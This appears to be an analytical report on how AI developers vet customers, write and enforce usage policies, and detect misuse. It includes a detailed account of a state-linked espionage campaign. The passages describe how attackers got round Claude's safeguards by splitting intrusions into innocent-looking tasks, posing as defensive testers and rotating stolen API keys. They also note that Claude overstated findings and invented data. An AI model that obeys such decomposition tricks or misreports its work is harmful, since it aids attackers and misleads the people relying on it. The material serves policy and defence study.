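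Anthropic has published a test comparing its access tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the company gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage cyber operations to plan and carry out, and ran each one five times under each set of safeguards. The public safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, 46 attempts were blocked at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, no attempts were blocked, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

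So the middle tier gives customers an offensive capability that the lowest tier mostly withholds. The four successes matter because Anthropic expects many ordinary companies to qualify for Defense Access and doesn't limit the number of users by default. But ten challenges is a small set, and the result doesn't show how well a determined customer would do by splitting an attack into innocent-looking pieces.

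### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models at the centre of the June export-control order, are the clearest case of a developer selling a capability to some customers and withholding it from others. They share one underlying model and differ mainly in their classifiers.

Anthropic says Fable's classifiers block three kinds of request. Some are plainly harmful, such as a request to chain several exploits together. Others are ambiguous, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which could come from an attacker or a defender. The rest are probably harmless, and Anthropic calls them a safety margin. The margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through, and someone who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only harmless work. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that this would annoy honest users. When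 Fable 5 blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

A week before the launch, in its post on expanding Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level cyber capabilities to everyone. Fable's release was consistent with that statement, because its safeguards were strong but imprecise and blocked a lot of legitimate security work along with attacks. Customers whom Anthropic trusted could do that work with Mythos. Without vetting, Anthropic would have had to choose between blocking defenders and helping attackers.

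Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 people ask for a working exploit and 50 of them intend to attack somebody. If their requests are worded the same way, no classifier can separate the attackers from the rest. Now suppose a vetting process stops 90 per cent of the attackers and approves 80 per cent of the honest applicants. It lets in 5 attackers and 760 honest applicants, so the attackers' share falls from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. It also turns away 190 honest applicants. The developer can reduce that number by asking for less evidence, but then more attackers get through.

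The classifiers have since become more precise, at least by Anthropic's account. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 per cent and biology blocks by about 40 per cent. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, fewer honest customers now need vetting, which would be better than processing their applications faster.

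Companies can also sell a model's capability without giving customers free use of the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced in August 2026 that Mythos 5 was available inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. Enterprise customers can now use Mythos 5.2 there without joining the Cyber Verification Program. They get a list of flaws and can track the repairs, which is much less useful to an attacker than a model they can instruct freely. An attacker could still benefit from learning about a flaw in widely used code.

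### Biology

Fable also blocks most biology research tasks, and organisations can apply for Mythos through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

Biology is a harder field to vet, because the worrying customers may have excellent credentials. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, describes a user affiliated with a military research institute who asked for help with a grant application in May 2026. The project aimed to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Other cases involved avian influenza and orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. As far as anyone has said, the people involved were real scientists at real institutions. Anthropic acknowledged that legitimate vaccine research often uses the same methods, and it declined to name anyone for fear of damaging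 such work.

Anthropic would have learned from an identity check where the chikungunya researcher worked, which would have helped because the employer was part of the worry. It would not have learned what the experiment was for. Approving access for biology therefore requires some judgement about the project itself. Research funders and university safety committees already make such judgements, and an AI company is not well placed to make them alone.

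Anthropic also used what it knew about accounts to limit some suspicious ones to older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. This gives a company an option between full service and a ban when the evidence is unclear.

### Age as a customer type

Customers have to provide much less information to prove their age than to prove a professional purpose, since the company needs only one fact. Anthropic uses an outside firm, Yoti, for age checks and lets users choose between several methods, one of which requires no identity document. Yoti deletes the images once it has checked the user's age, and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed.

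OpenAI introduced age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as when they are active and how old the account is, and applies stricter content rules to those classified as minors. Adults who are wrongly classified can correct the mistake with an identity check. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, went further and stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations in November 2025, after families sued the company and blamed its chatbots for harm to their children.

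Software that estimates age from faces inevitably misjudges some people near the cut-off. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested such software in 2024, the best algorithm was off by about three years on average on a large set of visa photographs. A service can allow for this by passing only people who look well over 18, but then many adults in their early twenties have to show an ID.

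Another problem with predicting age from behaviour is that most users are adults, so even a fairly accurate system flags many of them by mistake. If 10 per cent of users are minors and the system classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly, then out of 1,000 users it flags 90 minors and 90 adults, and misses 10 minors. Half the people it restricts are adults. That error rate may be acceptable when a wrongly flagged adult only has to take a selfie, but it would be far too high for deciding who gets help attacking a power grid.

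### How well vetting has held

A company can believe it has vetted a customer when its software has not done so properly. OpenAI has disclosed that it found a technical error in the verification for Daybreak Blue, withdrew access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It did not state in its notice how many accounts were affected or whether anyone misused one.

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission, having reached it through an outside contractor's systems. Anthropic said it was investigating. If the report is accurate, the group bypassed vetting entirely, so stricter application forms would not have stopped it. Restricting who can use a model therefore also depends on controlling the access that suppliers, cloud staff and others have for other reasons.

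These two cases do not show how often the checks fail, because the companies cannot count the false applicants they approved without noticing. Testers could estimate the failure rate by submitting fake applications, as regulators do when they send undercover buyers into shops. Until then, the best available evidence is the written requirements, which look strong against casual impostors but weaker against a state that can register a real company and wait a year.

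### The case for vetting, and its costs

Two papers from 2025 made the general case for restricting access before these programmes existed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* listed restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users among its defences against misuse. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued for keeping rogue actors from getting capabilities that could help build weapons, much as states try to keep them from getting fissile material.

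In cybersecurity, the argument for vetted access is mostly that it gives defenders time to find their flaws before attackers have similar models. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, since the count comes from a survey of only some partners. However, finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is fixed, and Anthropic says that verifying, disclosing and patching are now the bottleneck.

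#### Privacy

When Anthropic began asking some users for passports and driving licences in April 2026, TechRadar reported that users worried about what would happen to the data. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images and that Anthropic staff can look at them when necessary, such as during an appeal. It says it does not train models on them, but it will disclose them if the law requires it. The age check shows that a company can learn one fact about a user without keeping the document, and developers could do more of this for identity. This is harder for professional vetting, because a reviewer has to read about the applicant's employer and work. That file could endanger a researcher in a country that prosecutes people for reporting security flaws.

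#### Small and foreign defenders

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200. The October programme is much more open. Individuals can now apply for Defense Access, but they cannot get Red Team Access, however skilled they are. AppSec Santa had the impression that the early approvals favoured people with published work tied to a specific organisation. That is a sensible way to identify experts, but it misses people such as a competent administrator at a small hospital who has never given a conference talk.

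Foreign defenders face additional obstacles. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a list of 14 countries in Glasswing's June expansion, all of them friendly to the United States and none in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic reviews every new applicant for its top tier together with the US government, so a foreign grid operator that wants this access has to satisfy both. Attackers are not limited to targets in the listed countries. The countries left out benefit when Glasswing partners patch software they also use, but nobody is using Mythos to examine the systems those countries built themselves.

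#### Who is protected first

Anthropic's criterion of how many people an attack could harm is reasonable. Still, a private company chose which banks and software firms would get a head start of several months, and some of the first partners were its own investors and suppliers. Amazon and Google, which are both, also run a large share of the world's computing, so Anthropic could have chosen them without favouritism, and it is difficult for an outsider to tell whether it did.

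Applicants who are refused have little recourse. Anthropic publishes general grounds for refusal and lets people reapply after seven days. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a decision or explain the checks behind it. The secrecy is useful because an explanation would also help impostors improve their next attempt. An independent body that reviewed refusals in confidence would give applicants a way to appeal without revealing the checks to impostors. It would matter most for organisations such as water utilities, whose customers bear the consequences of a mistaken refusal.

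## What usage policies forbid, whom they exempt and whether they bind

Every customer, vetted or not, agrees to a usage policy. These policies are public, unlike identity checks and private contracts, so outsiders can compare them and see what each company has added or dropped over the years.

### Thirty policies in 2024

Klyman's survey compares the usage policies of 30 AI developers, though its data stop in April 2024. He listed every distinct use that the policies prohibited, which produced 127 categories. He then checked each policy against the combined list, recording a 1 if it contained the use in nearly identical wording and a 0 if it did not.

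A developer may still forbid something scored 0, because all 30 policies forbid content that breaks the law, and more than 40 of the 127 categories cover things that may be illegal anyway. Klyman finds that 26 policies name misinformation or disinformation but only 21 name child abuse material, and he suggests that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm. That may be true, but the general ban on illegal content could also explain the difference. Child abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, so the general ban covers it, whereas a lot of misinformation is legal, so a developer who wants to forbid it has to name it.

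Few policies named the uses that companies and governments now argue about most. Nine restricted political content, seven restricted weapons and seven restricted surveillance.

Klyman also measured how far pairs of policies agree, using the share of the 127 categories that both policies name or both leave out. The result depends heavily on how many uses each policy names. Anthropic's policy named the most, 69, while the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates named six. Even if Anthropic's policy includes all six, the two differ on 63 categories and agree on only 64, or about 50 per cent. But length doesn't explain all the disagreement. Meta's policy named 44 uses, so it could have agreed with Anthropic's on up to about 80 per cent of categories, but the actual figure was below 60 per cent. Amazon sells both companies' models, so it would have to enforce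 two quite different sets of rules.

Many restrictions protect the developer's business. Six developers banned training other models on their models' outputs, and another 16 banned building a competing service, which covers much the same thing. In total, 22 of the 30 developers had one of these bans, about three times the number that named weapons.

Klyman found very little information about enforcement. Of 14 developers that had contributed to a set of transparency reports, ten gave some general detail, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they explained their decisions. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy, though it is hard to believe that none of its users had broken the policy. Google's help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, now describes a mix of automated systems and human reviewers that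 look for violations, but not what they have found.

Safety researchers have only limited exemptions from usage policies. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. Anthropic now permits authorised security research on other people's systems, but anyone still needs its permission before jailbreaking Claude. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing".

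### Weapons, surveillance, hacking and politics

The rules of the three largest sellers of hosted models differ more than their similar headings suggest.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans designing, making and testing weapons, and the software that aims or fires them | Bans developing, procuring and using weapons, including conventional ones | Did not name weapons in Klyman's survey; bans illegal activity and violent extremism |
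| Surveillance | Bans tracking people without consent and building tools to do it | Bans unauthorised monitoring and profiling, and live biometric identification in public places | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent |
| Hacking | Bans attacks without the system owner's permission | Bans breaching other people's systems | Bans phishing and malware |
| Political persuasion | Bans deception, impersonation and voter suppression | Bans lobbying and campaign messaging at scale | Bans misinformation about democratic processes |

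OpenAI's weapons rule is the broadest of the three. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes it as covering "weapons development, procurement, or use". Under that wording, a police force could not use ChatGPT to compare prices for new pistols without some kind of approval.

The three companies disagree most about politics. Suppose a city council candidate wants to send 10,000 voters truthful letters, each adapted to the voter's neighbourhood. OpenAI would probably refuse, because its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Google would not object to honest letters. Anthropic would have refused in 2024, when it banned all campaigning, and in 2025, when it allowed political writing but not voter targeting. Since November 2026 it has allowed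 such letters, as long as the campaign obtained its data properly and does not hide that a machine wrote them.

Unlike the others, Google lets anyone claim an exception. Its December 2024 rewrite, announced in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, added no new bans but allowed some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses that would otherwise break the rules. According to Search Engine Journal, the exceptions also cover uses whose substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. These exceptions partly address Klyman's complaint that blanket bans block useful work, such as advice that keeps drug users safer, but they also make the policy harder to predict, because Google decides what counts as a substantial benefit.

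Meta and xAI have relied more on releasing model weights. The licence for Llama 2 included Meta's usage rules, which were very broad in places. For example, they banned uses that risk death or injury in the operation of "heavy machinery" but didn't define the term. Klyman thinks Meta could plausibly have accused a robotics company of breaking this rule by using the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands. The rules did not restrict political content. xAI released Grok-1 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict how the model is used.

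### Three reversals on military work

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google each relaxed a different kind of public commitment on military use.

Customers had to accept OpenAI's usage policy, which banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. OpenAI then deleted that line, reportedly to make partnerships with armed forces easier. It kept its ban on weapons, which was still in the policy when Klyman compiled his data that April. The change therefore allowed the large amount of military work that involves no weapons, such as logistics, translation and network security. It also shifted the dispute to the harder question of whether software that helps a commander choose targets counts as weapons use.

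Meta banned military use of its Llama models as a condition of their licence. In November 2024 it announced that American defence and security agencies, and contractors working for them, could use the models anyway. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model. The ban had not stopped them, and Meta could not cut off their access by closing an account. The ban had presumably deterred American contractors, because their lawyers check licence terms, so for a while it mainly restricted the military users Meta had least reason to fear.

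CNN's *Google erases promise not to use AI technology for weapons or surveillance* reports that earlier versions of Google's AI principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and other technology intended to injure people, and surveillance beyond international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. The list was a promise about Google's own conduct and did not bind customers, so removing it did not change what they could do. But Google gave up a commitment that employees and the public could have cited against a new contract.

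None of the three companies needed anyone's consent to make these changes, so a published policy is weak evidence of what a company will refuse to do two years later.

### Anthropic's revision of October 2026

Anthropic published a new version of its usage policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. It has more detailed rules on weapons than the June 2024 version, looser rules on politics and more precise rules on high-stakes decisions.

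#### Weapons

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) had a single line banning the production, modification, design, marketing or distribution of weapons. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* also covers putting weapons on drones or other unmanned vehicles, and software and components for testing or operating a weapon, including targeting and fire control. La Opinión's *Anthropic actualiza las reglas de Claude y prohíbe el maltrato extremo* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that people had tried to use its models to create guidance and control software for weapons.

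Much of the code involved is the same as in civilian products. A program that steers a drone to a set of coordinates could deliver medicine or a grenade. The new wording makes clear that delivering the grenade breaks the rules, but it does not help Anthropic tell the two projects apart.

Anthropic's policy on weapons sales is narrower than it was in 2024, when it banned marketing and distributing weapons. It now bans acquiring, selling or transferring them illegally. A licensed gun shop could apparently use Claude to write its advertisements. Anthropic also states that its rules do not exclude any industry as such, so an arms manufacturer can use Claude for its payroll.

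#### Policing and surveillance

The 2024 version of Anthropic's usage policy banned official law-enforcement uses except for a short list that included office work and analysing data to find missing persons. Anthropic said in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that it was rewriting this part because the exceptions had confused people, and that the rewrite did not change what the policy allowed.

The current version makes that claim hard to apply. Anthropic bans tracking people without their consent, whether live or by analysing data collected earlier, and expressly includes monitoring in police investigations. It lists exceptions, such as fraud checks that account holders have agreed to, journalism, and legal research by police and courts, but the list no longer includes missing persons. A detective who uses Claude to work out from phone records where a kidnapped child might be would seem to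 break the rule as written, even though Anthropic used to permit this explicitly and may well still intend to.

Anthropic also forbids using Claude to decide or suggest whom the police should investigate, arrest or charge. The ban applies even if a person reviews Claude's output, although such review makes it acceptable to use Claude for decisions about loans, jobs and medical treatment.

#### Hacking

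Most of the rules on hacking depend on whether the system's owner has given permission. With permission, a person may look for flaws, exploit them and build tools to do so, if the law allows. Read this way, the policy would permit the denial-of-service test that the twelve-person firm's client had approved, although Anthropic's safeguards block it. Anthropic acknowledges in general terms that the policy and the safeguards can differ, noting that a blocked request is not in itself evidence of a violation.

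#### Elections

Anthropic's 2024 ban covered lobbying and any promotion of a candidate, party or issue. The company narrowed it in 2025 after users complained that it hindered policy research and civic education. The latest revision also drops the blanket ban on personalised voter targeting. The apparent reason, according to Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026), is that this ban could have blocked harmless work such as translating voter guides or explaining how to correct a mistake on a postal ballot.

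Anthropic assumes that deception is the main danger. That assumption is reasonable for letters about potholes, but honest persuasion by a very capable model could also be a problem if only one side can afford it, and the current rules do not cover that.

#### Decisions about people, and machines

When Claude is used to make recommendations in any of eleven areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the output and the customer to tell the people affected that AI was involved. If a landlord has Claude rank applicants for a flat, someone with the authority to change the ranking must review it first. An insurer may let Claude approve a claim in full without review, but may not let it reject a claim or pay only part of one without review. In 2025 these duties applied only to consumer-facing outputs. They now apply to anyone who uses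 Claude to make such a recommendation, including an employer who screens job applicants internally.

New rules for machinery apply when Claude controls equipment that could injure somebody and no human approves each action. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it. The equipment must also stop or stay in a safe state if the connection to Claude fails, and its limits on speed, force and so on must come from a controller that does not depend on the model.

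These duties are sensible, but Anthropic can rarely check compliance. Even if it sees the landlord's request, it does not see whether anybody read the ranking before the rejection letters went out.

#### Cruelty to the model

Most of the press coverage was about a ban on "sustained and needless" cruelty towards Claude. Anthropic says the ban applies only to extreme cases and that ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research are still allowed, though Hindustan Times notes that the company has not published a full definition of abusive behaviour. Ending the conversation will remain the main response. In *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), the law firm Marks & Clerk expects the rule to matter less in practice than the headlines suggested.

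#### A lower threshold for action

In 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to limit or close an account if it learned that the user had violated its usage policy. It may now act on suspicion of a violation, and it has added a warning to the possible responses. The lower threshold lets it stop an attack before it has proof, but also gives an innocent customer weaker grounds for contesting its decision.

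### The exception for governments

A *government exception* is a clause or contract that lets a public body use a model under rules different from the public usage policy. Anthropic's clause lets the company sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the policy's restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authorities, if the contract's restrictions and the safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". The clause's wording is identical in the 2024 and current versions.

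The clause gives Anthropic wide power to relax its restrictions for governmental customers. It names no country, so it could apply to any government that Anthropic is willing to serve, and it names no restriction that Anthropic would refuse to relax. It is also unclear whether a private contractor working for an agency counts as a governmental customer. The public list of banned surveillance uses includes battlefield management, for example, but a reader of the policy cannot tell whether some army has a contract that permits it.

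American agencies use Claude for work well beyond office tasks. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, mentions intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation. He was writing during a dispute with the Pentagon over the limits on such use.

OpenAI requires its own review and approval before anyone uses its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes. In an account that Amnesty International published in June, OpenAI (2026) listed mass domestic surveillance, war crimes and torture among the illegal activities it prohibits. If a government passed a law permitting such surveillance, a prohibition on illegal activity would no longer clearly cover it, but a prohibition on the surveillance itself still would.

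Anthropic reserves the decision for itself, while OpenAI argues in its principles for national security partnerships that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, for what purposes and within what limits. OpenAI's view has some merit, since nobody elected either company. But the argument is much weaker when the agency that wants the model also interprets the law, and when the contract is secret, so voters and legislators can't object to it.

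An exception to a usage policy can be justified. Intelligence analysts have legitimate reasons to study people who have not consented, and a contract may include safeguards that a public policy cannot, such as an audit or a list of approved users. But outsiders cannot assess the exception or its safeguards without seeing the terms. Companies could publish the categories of use they have exempted and the limits they kept, without naming the agency or describing its operations.

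### What makes a policy binding

A usage policy is part of a contract when the model runs on the developer's servers. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) incorporates the policy, and people accept both by using the service. If they break the contract, the company could sue them, but in practice it closes their account, which takes minutes and doesn't require going to court.

Businesses have more to lose than individuals from breaking a usage policy. A company that has built its customer service on Claude cannot easily do without it, and Marks & Clerk warns that the company may be responsible for what its own users do. If strangers use a shop's chatbot to write scam emails, the shop may be in breach. Marks & Clerk therefore advises businesses to check whether their own terms cover such conduct. A sensible shop would also watch for misuse to avoid having its access terminated, and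 would thereby do some of the developer's enforcement. Klyman similarly expects companies to comply out of legal caution, but doubts that policies change the average individual's behaviour much.

#### Once the weights are copied

Open-weight licences lack this backing. Suppose a developer publishes a model under a licence that bans surveillance. Ana accepts the licence, downloads the model, adapts it and posts her version online. Boris downloads Ana's version and uses it to track his employees. Boris never made an agreement with the developer, so the developer probably has no contract to enforce against him.

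Developers try to solve this by making the restrictions follow the model. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, for instance, covers derivatives of the released models as well as the originals. A copyright licence can work this way, because anyone who copies a protected work needs permission, even if they have never dealt with the owner. But it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. Klyman also cites an argument that these licences would be ineffective even if it did, because licensees have no duty to enforce the restrictions against the next user and the developer cannot sue that user.

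Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, and Peter Henderson, a computer scientist and lawyer at Princeton, extended this doubt to hosted models in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). They argue that copyright probably protects neither a model's weights nor its outputs, because it requires a human author, and a training process generates the weights while the model generates the outputs. The developer then has to rely on contract law, which in the United States is mostly state law. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, and a ban on copying or reusing uncopyrightable text closely resembles such a claim. They consider bans on building competing models especially vulnerable, and they observed that no developer had yet sued for damages or an injunction over such terms.

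The American cases closest to the question point in different directions, and none of them concerns an AI usage policy.

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that banned commercial use of a telephone directory on disc, although it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings.
- In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), another appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source software licence could infringe copyright. That helps developers only if copyright protects weights as it protects code.
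- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a trial judge in California dismissed the social network's claims against a company that had collected public posts, partly because the claims conflicted with federal copyright law.

Developers can cite *ProCD* for the view that a contract may restrict what copyright leaves free, and their opponents can cite *Bright Data* against it. Lemley and Henderson's doubts seem strongest for bans on training with a model's outputs, because such bans resemble a claim to own the text. Their doubts seem weaker for a ban on using a hosted service to break into a hospital's network, because that ban restricts conduct that criminal law already forbids.

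For hosted models, the legal doubt also matters less, because a company can stop answering someone's requests without going to court. It matters most after the harm is done. If a rival has already collected millions of outputs, closing its accounts does not get them back, and a lawsuit may be the only remedy left. Lemley and Henderson think lawmakers, rather than companies, should distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones. A statute would bind Boris as well as Ana, and an elected body would have written it.

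### Cut-offs for commercial reasons

Companies can also close accounts for reasons unrelated to safety. Earlier in 2026, Google restricted some subscribers to Antigravity, its AI coding tool, who had connected their accounts to OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running AI agents. Varun Mohan, a Google DeepMind engineer quoted by Business Today, blamed a "massive increase in malicious usage" that had degraded the service for others. He also said that Google had limited capacity, and that some of those affected had not known they were breaking the terms and would be given a way to regain access.

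"Malicious" seems a strong word for people who did not know about the rule. Mohan attributed the problem largely to capacity. A subscriber pays a fixed price, and an agent that runs all day can use far more computing power than a person typing. Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, called the restrictions "draconian" and said that Anthropic at least contacted him about problems first.

Anthropic had also barred customers from using their subscriptions through outside tools. Its current policy bans services that route requests through consumer subscriptions, in the same section as its rules against using stolen payment cards and evading a ban. The rule may improve safety, because a service that passes on strangers' requests hides who is making them. But it also protects Anthropic's prices, and a user who breaks it faces the same penalties as one who writes malware.

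OpenAI plans to end Cursor's access to its models because of who owns the company. Cursor makes a code editor that lets programmers use models from several developers. OpenAI announced the plan in August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor. SpaceX also owns the developer of Grok, a competitor to ChatGPT, so the sale gave a rival an interest in a business that handles large numbers of OpenAI's outputs. That is an obvious commercial reason for OpenAI to refuse service, but the sale did not make the programmers who use Cursor any more dangerous.

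Anthropic's ownership rule for Chinese companies works the same way and also protects Anthropic from rivals, but there is a security argument for it. A developer that wants people to believe such arguments would benefit from stating separately which of its refusals are commercial. Otherwise, customers will reasonably suspect it of citing safety to justify whatever refusals suit its business.

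## How violations are detected and punished

A company may take weeks to detect misuse, though it can then close the account within minutes. Harmful requests are rare among millions of ordinary ones, and many of them look ordinary. Developers therefore use software to flag suspicious traffic and have human investigators handle the most serious cases.

### From a flag to a ban

Suppose a gang uses 40 accounts with an AI developer to run romance scams. It asks for affectionate messages, translations and replies to a lonely widower. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who wanted this kind of help to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a foreigner. Most such requests don't appear to break any rule. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places much of what the company investigates in a "gray zone" that resembles normal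 use.

Software usually detects possible violations first. To find known images of child sexual abuse, developers use *hash matching*, which reduces each uploaded image to a short code and compares it with the codes of images already on file. This method rarely flags an image wrongly, but it misses new material. Classifiers can recognise new material and judge text, but they are wrong more often. In our example, a classifier might flag a request to write a message explaining why an army doctor needs gift cards.

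An investigator then looks for related accounts. People who run many accounts tend to reuse a payment card, a device, a network address or a prompt, and any of these could link the flagged account to the other 39. One affectionate message from a supposed army doctor proves little, but 40 accounts used to send the same life story to different people suggest an organized operation.

Some cases start outside the company. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodia-based scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that the company also takes user reports about the features the law covers. Newspaper reporting led Microsoft to withdraw services from an Israeli military unit in 2025.

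Anthropic may penalise a violation by warning the customer, throttling the account (slowing it down or capping its requests), or limiting, suspending or terminating access. Warnings work differently on the API, where they depend on thresholds of violating behaviour across the customer's entire account, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. If a dating app builds its chat assistant on Claude and our gang uses the app, the gang's messages count towards the developer's total, so the developer gets the warning and has to find the gang on its own.

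A user banned by Anthropic can appeal by logging in with the closed account and filling in a form. Anthropic lets banned users delete their accounts and export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. If Anthropic has put a whole organisation on hold, its members can request a review. The company promises no deadline for a decision and warns that replies are currently slower than usual.

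A ban only keeps the gang off one company's services. To do more, the developer has to tell others, such as the police, the victims, or the platforms where the gang meets its victims. OpenAI passed further information from the Cambodian case to industry partners and authorities. Reports of child sexual abuse material go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports.

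### What the developer cannot see

Investigators need records of past activity. Under zero data retention, nobody can search old prompts for the other 39 accounts. Anthropic's investigators also can't search AWS's logs to check whether someone they have just banned is a Bedrock customer. They would have to ask AWS to check and give it enough detail to identify the person.

Stolen API keys are even harder to deal with, because the traffic appears to come from a legitimate customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software rotated between the keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' requests. In another case, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three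 weeks. Vetting the owners would not have helped in either case. The developer has to notice that a trusted customer's behavior has changed, and suspending the account also cuts off the victim of the theft.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had used customers' stolen API keys to reach OpenAI's models on Azure, bypassed the safeguards to make harmful images, and sold the access to others. The court let Microsoft seize a website used in the scheme. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A lawsuit can expose the people involved and take away their infrastructure, which closing an account cannot do. But it is slow, and a defendant in Iran has little reason to obey a US court.

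Developers also see only the part of an operation that passes through their own models. When OpenAI announced its February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, it noted that hostile users seldom keep to one platform and sometimes use several AI models at different stages. Each developer may then see a few pieces that look harmless.

### The GTG-1002 espionage case

The best-documented example of the whole process is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

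The operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A person chose a target, and the framework split the attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Claude received these tasks one at a time, so each looked legitimate. The operators also claimed to work for real security firms carrying out defensive tests.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it to break in, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. At its busiest, the campaign sent several requests per second.

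That volume helped expose the group. Anthropic writes that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, so the false cover story worked for single requests and failed only once a pattern was visible. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published its account in November.

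How long the campaign ran before mid-September is not public. That figure would be the most useful one for judging the enforcement, because an attacker caught on the second day does much less damage than one caught in the third month. The campaign must have lasted at least several days, since Claude kept track of operations across sessions over that span and the group had time to steal and sort data.

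The bans ended the group's use of those accounts but did not recover the stolen data or remove the attackers from networks they had already entered. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its continuing access to other teams. The notification probably helped those victims more than the bans did. The group could also rebuild with another model, since most of its tools were standard open-source programs. Anthropic strengthened its classifiers and began work on earlier detection, but it wrote in its September 2026 report that the same way of operating had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

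#### Doubts about the account

AI CERTs, a training company, reports that some researchers, whom it does not name, urged caution because there had been little independent validation. Anthropic's own report gives clear grounds for caution. It identifies no victims, does not show the evidence for blaming the Chinese state, and contains no *indicators of compromise*, the network addresses and file fingerprints that defenders use to search their own systems for the same intruder. The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent rests on Anthropic's analysis of request volumes and timing, which nobody outside the company can repeat.

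The figure also doesn't measure how well Claude did its share of the work. Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work.

Anthropic had mixed incentives. Admitting that spies used its product is embarrassing, but claiming "unprecedented" autonomy also makes the product sound powerful, and the report recommends AI for defence. The intrusions and bans probably happened much as described. The degree of autonomy and the attribution are less certain, and in a September 2026 report Anthropic itself described the campaign as "suspected" state-sponsored. That report includes indicators of compromise for several other operations, so outsiders have more to check.

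### What the threat reports contain

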